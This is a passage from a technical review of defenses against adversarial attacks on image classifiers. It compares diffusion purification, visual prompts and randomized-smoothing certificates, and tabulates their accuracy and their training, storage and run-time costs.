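$$\phi = H\,\mathrm{clip}\big(\phi_{\text{est}},\, \phi_{\text{in}}-r,\, \phi_{\text{in}}+r\big) + (1-H)\,\phi_{\text{est}}.$$

Suppose a slow wave has amplitude 0.20 and phase 40 degrees in the input image, and the model's estimates are 0.17 and 62 degrees. If $r$ is 10 degrees, the purifier keeps the amplitude at 0.20 and limits the phase to 50 degrees. For a fast wave, it uses the model's estimates for both amplitude and phase.

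In *MANI-Pure*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) change the noising step to put more noise into the weak, high frequencies, where attacks concentrate. (They are a different group from the one that designed the frequency prompts.) MANI-Pure divides the input image's spectrum into bands and gives each band a weight of $1/(M^\gamma + \epsilon_0)$, where $M$ is the band's average amplitude and $\epsilon_0$ prevents division by zero. With γ = 1.8, a band with an average amplitude of 1 gets about 12 times the weight of a band with an average of 4.

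The published formula doesn't seem to do that, though the code may work differently. The formula transforms the weights into a map over the pixels and multiplies independent Gaussian noise by the map. The resulting noise is stronger in some parts of the picture than in others, but its expected power is the same at every frequency. The ablation also suggests that the adaptive noise has a small effect. Adding it to DiffPure raised accuracy under PGD from 85.55 to 86.33 percent on 512 pictures, a difference of four pictures. The method of Pei and colleagues alone raised accuracy to 90.17 percent.

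Huang, Wu and colleagues tested both methods on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They used standard AutoAttack and a PGD attack with only ten steps and ten random draws. All results are percentages.

| Classifier | Purifier | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | DiffPure | 86.52 | 85.55 | 85.35 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | Pei and colleagues | 91.77 | 90.17 | 90.82 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | MANI-Pure | 94.14 | 91.02 | 92.19 |
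| WideResNet-28-10 | DiffPure | 90.07 | 56.84 | 63.30 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Pei and colleagues | 92.19 | 59.39 | 77.35 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | MANI-Pure | 92.57 | 61.32 | 78.69 |

The CLIP results are doubtful measurements of robustness. With DiffPure, PGD lowers accuracy by one point on CLIP and 33 points on the WideResNet, although CLIP without a purifier falls to 2.15 percent. The attack probably had no useful gradients through the purifier in the CLIP tests. Huang, Wu and colleagues don't specify how they computed the gradients.

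The WideResNet figures are more plausible, but the DiffPure results appear to be copied from Lee and Kim with errors. The clean accuracy is identical to theirs, and the two robust accuracies differ by one digit each (56.84 instead of 46.84, and 63.30 instead of 63.60). If they were copied, the comparison is uneven, because DiffPure was tested against 200 steps of PGD and MANI-Pure against ten.

These purifiers and the frequency prompts both rely on low frequencies being relatively safe. The frequency prompts add a stored pattern to the upper frequencies without removing the attacker's perturbation, whereas the purifiers replace those frequencies with newly generated ones, so the perturbation there survives only if it influences what the diffusion model generates.

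The difference from PAP is larger for phase. Suppose an attack shifts a slow wave from 0 to 9 degrees, and PAP's phase prompt adds 30 degrees to it. The wave reaches the classifier at 39 degrees instead of 30, so the 9-degree error remains. The purifier of Pei and colleagues can bring the phase back to 0 if the diffusion model estimates it correctly and $r$ is at least 9 degrees. If $r$ is 5 degrees, the purifier can bring the phase no closer to 0 than 4 degrees.

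Keeping low-frequency amplitudes also keeps any change the attacker makes to them. This may matter little within a small L∞ budget, because low-frequency perturbations do less damage at the same size. It matters more against an attacker without that limit, such as the one in *DiffBreak*. MANI-Pure's tests include no low-frequency attack.

### What can a defender prove?

Randomized smoothing turns added noise into a proof. The system labels many noisy copies of a picture and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter showed in 2019 that if the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the winning label has a probability of at least $p > 1/2$, then no change with an L2 size below

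$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the answer. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The result holds for any attack, including one that knows the whole system. It also holds for any classifier, so a denoiser can clean each noisy copy first. This helps because ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy pictures, and a denoiser makes the vote more decisive.

DiffPure's first step already adds Gaussian noise, apart from a rescaling. At $t^* = 0.1$, σ is about 0.17 on a 0 to 1 pixel scale. If 90 percent of runs return "dog", the certified radius, ignoring sampling error, is $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(0.9) \approx 0.17 \times 1.28 \approx 0.22$, which means that no smaller L2 change can alter the majority answer.

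The certified radius is small compared with the attack budgets. A radius of 0.22 covers a change of only one level, or 1/255, in each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture. Even if 100,000 runs all agreed, the radius at 99.9 percent confidence would be about 0.65, while a change of eight levels in every value has an L2 size of 1.74. Kassis and colleagues add that certificates require thousands of runs per picture and don't cover larger changes that are still imperceptible. The certificate also applies only to the vote across runs, so a single DiffPure run has none. The theorem doesn't directly cover MANI-Pure or the method of Sun and colleagues, because their noise depends on the picture the attacker supplies.

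Oh, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Adaptation of Foundation Models with Black-Box Visual Prompting*, connect visual prompts with this theory. Their method, BlackVIP, lies between a stored prompt and a denoiser. A small network $v$ generates a separate prompt for each picture, and the classifier receives

$$\tilde{x} = \mathrm{clip}\big(x + s\,v(x)\big),$$

where $s$ sets the prompt's strength. BlackVIP trains this network by comparing the classifier's outputs for slightly different prompts, so it needs neither the classifier's weights nor a substitute model. Its purpose is to adapt models to new tasks and to shifts in the data. Oh and colleagues present the link to smoothing as an explanation of why prompted models generalize, and they claim improved robustness without explicit robust training.

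A smoothing certificate centered on the prompted picture $\tilde{x}$ would not automatically protect the original $x$. The smoothing theorem requires Gaussian noise and a vote, while BlackVIP's prompt is a learned pattern. A defender could add the noise after the prompt and then take the vote, but the attacker changes the picture before the prompt is added. Suppose smoothing certifies a radius $R = 0.30$ around $\tilde{x}$, and the attacker changes $x$ by 0.20, which causes the prompt to change by 0.15. The prompted picture can then move by up to 0.35, which is more than the certified radius. If the prompt never changes by more than $L$ times the attacker's change, the safe radius around $x$ is $R/(1+L)$. With $L = 0.75$, the ratio in this example, that radius is about 0.17.

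A universal pixel prompt avoids the difficulty because it shifts every picture by the same amount, so a radius that is valid around the prompted picture is also valid around the original. Class-wise prompts are the worst case because a tiny change to the picture can change which prompt is applied, which can move the prompted picture a long way.

A defender can get a certificate around the original picture with any of these designs by adding the noise first and running the complete prompt pipeline on every noisy copy. The theorem then applies whatever the prompts do. The radius would depend on how often a frozen classifier with a prompt labels noisy pictures correctly. Chen, Xu and the designers of the frequency prompts do not report that rate.

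## What does each defense cost to train, store and run?

Visual prompts usually take much less compute to run than denoisers, but PAP takes about as much to train as an adversarially trained model. PAP generates attacks during training, with ten steps of PGD on every batch, although Xu and colleagues recommend prompts for their efficiency and criticize adversarial training for the same requirement. Frequency prompts avoid that computation, but a full-size set for ImageNet contains more values than the transformer it protects has parameters.

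### Training

Most of the computation in training comes from running the network, so counting passes gives a fair estimate of the total. One forward pass, from image to scores, counts here as one unit of work. As a rule of thumb, computing the gradient for the pixels takes about one more unit, and computing it for the weights takes another.

Each PGD step computes the scores and the pixel gradient, so ten steps take 20 units of compute per picture. Standard adversarial training then updates the weights on the attacked picture, which takes another 3 units, for a total of 23.

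PAP uses the same 20 units for its attack. Three of its four losses also need a pass through the network, while the reconstruction loss compares pixels directly. Each of these passes takes 2 units because the frozen weights need no gradients, which brings the total to 26. Most of the computation is in the attack, where freezing the weights saves nothing because the attack never uses their gradients.

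The same method gives the other totals below. They follow from the published objectives with a ten-step attack and are not measured times.

| Method | Attack | Learning | Total units per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Frequency prompts | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Standard adversarial training | 20 | 3 | 23 |
| TRADES or MART | 20 | 6 | 26 |
| Universal adversarial prompt | 20 | 4 | 24 |
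| PAP | 20 | 6 | 26 |
| C-AVP, ten classes | 20 | 22 | 42 |

C-AVP takes the most compute to train because its extra losses compare all the prompts on every clean picture. With ten classes, each picture needs ten prompted copies. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the objective as written would take 2,022 units per picture, 88 times as much as standard adversarial training. The formula uses every prompt, but a defender could compare only a few randomly chosen ones at each update.

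These totals cover one pass through the training data, but PAP makes 100 passes. They also exclude training the target model. Adversarial training can produce the classifier and its defense in a single run, whereas prompts require a classifier that is already trained.

Frequency prompts clearly take the least computation to train, though the training run is still long for a method that leaves the model unchanged. Huang and colleagues trained theirs for 100 epochs on four RTX A6000 graphics cards, in batches of 1,024 images. They had also fine-tuned the classifier for 100 epochs on ImageNet. By the unit count, learning the prompts took about two thirds as much computation as that fine-tuning, or about the same amount if the encoder had to reassign each image to a cluster in every epoch.

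PAP could be trained with much less compute. Its standard training attacks appear to ignore the prompts, and the target model never changes, so the attack on a given picture could stay the same throughout training. Xu and colleagues' algorithm recomputes the attacks for every batch, but a defender could compute each one once, store the result, and crop or flip the attacked picture as needed. Over 100 epochs, this would reduce the work from 2,600 units per picture to about 620. The shortcut wouldn't work for prompts trained against an attacker who knows them, because those attacks have to change whenever the prompts do, or for adversarial training, because the model's weights keep changing.

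A defender can also reuse one trained defense across several models. PAP's prompts work on networks they were not trained for, at least against the attacks Xu and colleagues used. A diffusion model can also protect many classifiers, and because it is trained without attacks, a defender can download one and do no training.

Separate prompts need a lot of data as well as computation. On CIFAR-10, PAP learns 6,144 numbers for each class from 5,000 training pictures. On Tiny-ImageNet, it learns 24,576 numbers for each class from 500 pictures, which is about 40 times fewer pictures per learned number. With PAP's batch size of 256 and Tiny-ImageNet's 200 classes, an average batch contains only one or two pictures of each class. This may partly explain why PAP gained so little on Tiny-ImageNet. The frequency prompts have a similar problem, with about one picture per cluster in each batch.

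### Storage

Storage for separate prompts grows with the number of prompts and the number of pixels. The sizes below assume four bytes per number. The last row also assumes 224-by-224-pixel images and a full-size prompt for each of the three color channels.

| Prompts | Calculation | Numbers | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-AVP, CIFAR-10 | 10 × 2,304 | 23,040 | 0.09 MB |
| PAP, CIFAR-10 | 10 × 2 × 3,072 | 61,440 | 0.25 MB |
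| PAP, Tiny-ImageNet | 200 × 2 × 12,288 | 4,915,200 | 19.7 MB |
| Frequency prompts, ImageNet | 1,000 × 150,528 | 150,528,000 | 602 MB |

PAP's prompts take up negligible storage on CIFAR-10, with about 0.6 percent as many numbers as the ResNet18 has parameters. On a normally trained model, the defender can delete half of the prompts, because the amplitude prompts end up with a weight of zero.

At an ordinary photograph resolution of 224 by 224 pixels, however, PAP would need 301,056 numbers per class. With 37 classes, its prompts would contain more numbers than the ResNet18's 11 million weights. Prompts for all of ImageNet would take up about 1.2 gigabytes.

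The frequency prompts take up more space than the transformer they defend, which has about 86 million weights (344 megabytes), so storing a second, adversarially trained copy of the transformer would take less space than storing the prompts. The defense also stores 1,000 cluster centers, which are small. If it uses the encoder from before fine-tuning to choose prompts, it has to store that encoder too, which adds roughly 86 million weights.

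The defender can convert each frequency prompt once into the equivalent pixel pattern and store only that. This avoids the doubled storage that the spectrum's complex numbers might otherwise need, and it removes the Fourier transforms at test time.

Using fewer prompts saves space but reduces robustness. A set of 500 prompts takes 75 million numbers to store and a universal frequency prompt takes 150,528, but both did worse under AutoAttack than the full set of 1,000.

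A few hundred megabytes of storage hardly matter on a server, and the defense needs only one prompt, of about 0.6 megabytes, for each picture. The storage matters more on a phone, or to a company that chose prompts to avoid storing a second model.

### Passes per picture

An adversarially trained model classifies a picture in one pass, as an ordinary model of the same size does. But the most robust ones are large. The leading CIFAR-10 model has about 33 times as many weights as a ResNet18, so a defender who wants its 75 percent robust accuracy must run a much bigger network on every picture.

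A universal pixel prompt also needs only one pass through the network, plus adding the prompt to the image. PAP needs two passes, one to predict a label and one to classify the image with that label's prompts. Its Fourier transforms add very little computation compared with a pass.

Frequency prompts need two or three forward passes per picture. The defense extracts features to choose a prompt, then classifies both the original and the prompted picture. Extracting the features and classifying the original can share a pass if the features come from the classifier itself, but not if they come from the encoder before fine-tuning.

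C-AVP needs one pass for every class: ten on CIFAR-10, 200 on Tiny-ImageNet and 1,000 on ImageNet. Xu and colleagues give this as their reason for using the predicted label to choose a prompt instead. With PAP, trying all ten prompts takes five times as much computation as using the predicted label and raises accuracy under AutoAttack by only one point.

Defenses that tune a prompt on each picture run much more slowly than those that use a stored prompt, whose main practical advantage is speed. For each picture, R-TPT's standard setup runs 64 views through CLIP's image encoder and then takes a tuning step through the text encoder.

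Diffusion purifiers are even slower. With 100 noising steps, DiffPure needs about 100 passes through the diffusion model before the classifier runs. A majority vote over 11 purified copies would raise this to about 1,100 passes. A purifier that denoised in a single step would avoid most of this slowdown, because it would need only one pass through the denoiser and one through the classifier. It could still be slower than PAP if its denoiser were larger than the classifier.

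### C-AVP's reported speed

Chen and colleagues report that C-AVP takes 1.4 times as long as the undefended model. They compare it with three defenses that do more work on each picture:

- *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Close-loop Control* (Zhuotong Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) corrects the network's internal activations.
- *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models* (Yoon, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) adds noise and removes it with a generative model.
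- *Online Adversarial Purification Based on Self-supervision* (Shi, Holtz and colleagues, 2021) adjusts the picture until the predictions for altered copies agree.

Chen and colleagues applied all four defenses to a normally trained ResNet18. Accuracies are percentages.

| Defense | Inference time | Clean | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-AVP | 1.4× | 57.6 | 34.8 |
| Close-loop control | 59× | 56.1 | 50.6 |
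| Score-based purification | 176× | 91.1 | 40.3 |
| Self-supervised purification | 518× | 85.9 | 0.4 |

C-AVP is by far the fastest, but score-based purification has 33 points more clean accuracy and also did better under attack. Even under the stronger attack that Croce and colleagues used, purification kept about as much accuracy as C-AVP did under PGD-10.

The figure of 1.4 seems too low for ten passes per picture, and Chen and colleagues don't explain how they timed it. The most likely explanation is that they ran the ten copies as one batch. A graphics processor handles many pictures in parallel, and a single 32-by-32 picture leaves most of it idle, so ten copies can take little longer than one. They still require ten times as much computation, so a busy server that already fills its batches would classify only about a tenth as many pictures per second with C-AVP. Chen and colleagues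 may instead have timed only the final pass with the chosen prompt, although the ratio should then be close to 1.

PAP's two passes can't overlap this way because the second depends on the label from the first. For a single image on an idle processor, PAP could be slower than C-AVP even though it does a fifth of the computation.

The other three times exactly match those published by Croce and colleagues, so Chen and colleagues appear to have reused them. Croce and colleagues caution that such ratios depend on the classifier, the hardware and how well the code is optimized. The 42-fold speedup claimed for C-AVP is 59 divided by 1.4, so it probably combines measurements from two setups. Counting ten passes instead of 1.4 would reduce the advantage over the fastest rival to about sixfold. With 200 classes, C-AVP would need more computation than the score-based purifier's 176-fold run time suggests,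 unless the purifier also slowed down on the larger images.

### Does a slower defense protect better?

Croce and colleagues timed all nine test-time defenses they re-evaluated, including these three. The last column shows how many percentage points each defense added to the underlying model's robust accuracy, at 8/255 except where marked.

| What the defense does at test time | Inference time | Change in robust accuracy |
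|---|---|---|
| Passes features through a differential-equation layer | 2× | −1.7 |
| Takes one step guided by a jointly trained network | 4× | +4.9 |
| Raises confidence in the predicted label | 8× | 0.0 |
| Lowers a detector's estimate that the picture was attacked | 40× | −5.5 |
| Raises the loss summed over all labels | 46× | −2.0 |
| Adds offsets to internal activations (2/255) | 59× | +5.6 |
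| Adds noise, then denoises with a generative model | 176× | +33.7 |
| Restores structure measured by a contrastive loss | 407× | −1.0 |
| Makes predictions on altered copies agree | 518× | +3.7 |

Extra computation produced a large improvement only for the generative denoiser. The two slowest defenses added less than four points or made the model worse. Croce and colleagues question whether defenses with such run times are usable at all. Prompts compare well on speed because PAP, with two passes, is as fast as the fastest entry in the table.

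### The cost of testing

Attacking a slow defense takes even longer than running it. Lee and Kim's PGD attack on DiffPure sent 4,000 noisy copies of each picture through a version of the purifier. This much computation limits how many pictures a tester can use.

Stored prompts are much easier to test thoroughly, except in the case of C-AVP. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, it ran out of memory on ImageNet under both the Carlini-Wagner attack and AutoAttack. Trying every prompt multiplies the intermediate results that an attack has to store. But C-AVP also ran out of memory under Carlini-Wagner on the texture dataset, which has only 47 classes, so the number of classes can't be the whole explanation. A tester could use less memory by running a few prompts at a time and adding up their gradients, but this would take longer.

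### The costs side by side

The next table combines the counts with the loss of clean accuracy, in percentage points. Training is measured in units per picture per epoch, and the storage column includes only what the defense adds to the target model. DiffPure's accuracy loss is approximate because it is measured against Xu and colleagues' undefended network of the same architecture.

| Defense and data | Training | Extra numbers stored | Cost of running | Clean accuracy lost |
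|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal adversarial prompt, CIFAR-10 | 24 | 2,304 | 1 pass | 67.2 |
| C-AVP, CIFAR-10 | 42 | 23,040 | 10 passes | 37.4 |
| PAP, CIFAR-10 | 26 | 61,440 | 2 passes | 7.7 |
| PAP, Tiny-ImageNet | 26 | 4.9 million | 2 passes | 9.3 |
| Frequency prompts, ImageNet | 2 to 3 | At least 150 million | 2 or 3 passes | 0.9 |
| Standard adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 23 | None | 1 pass | 10.6 |
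| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 26 | None | 1 pass | 13.2 |
| MART, CIFAR-10 | 26 | None | 1 pass | 14.5 |
| Score-based purification, CIFAR-10 | Generative model, no attacks | A generative model | 176× base time | 3.8 |
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10 | Diffusion model, no attacks | A diffusion model | About 100 diffusion passes and 1 classifier pass | About 6 |
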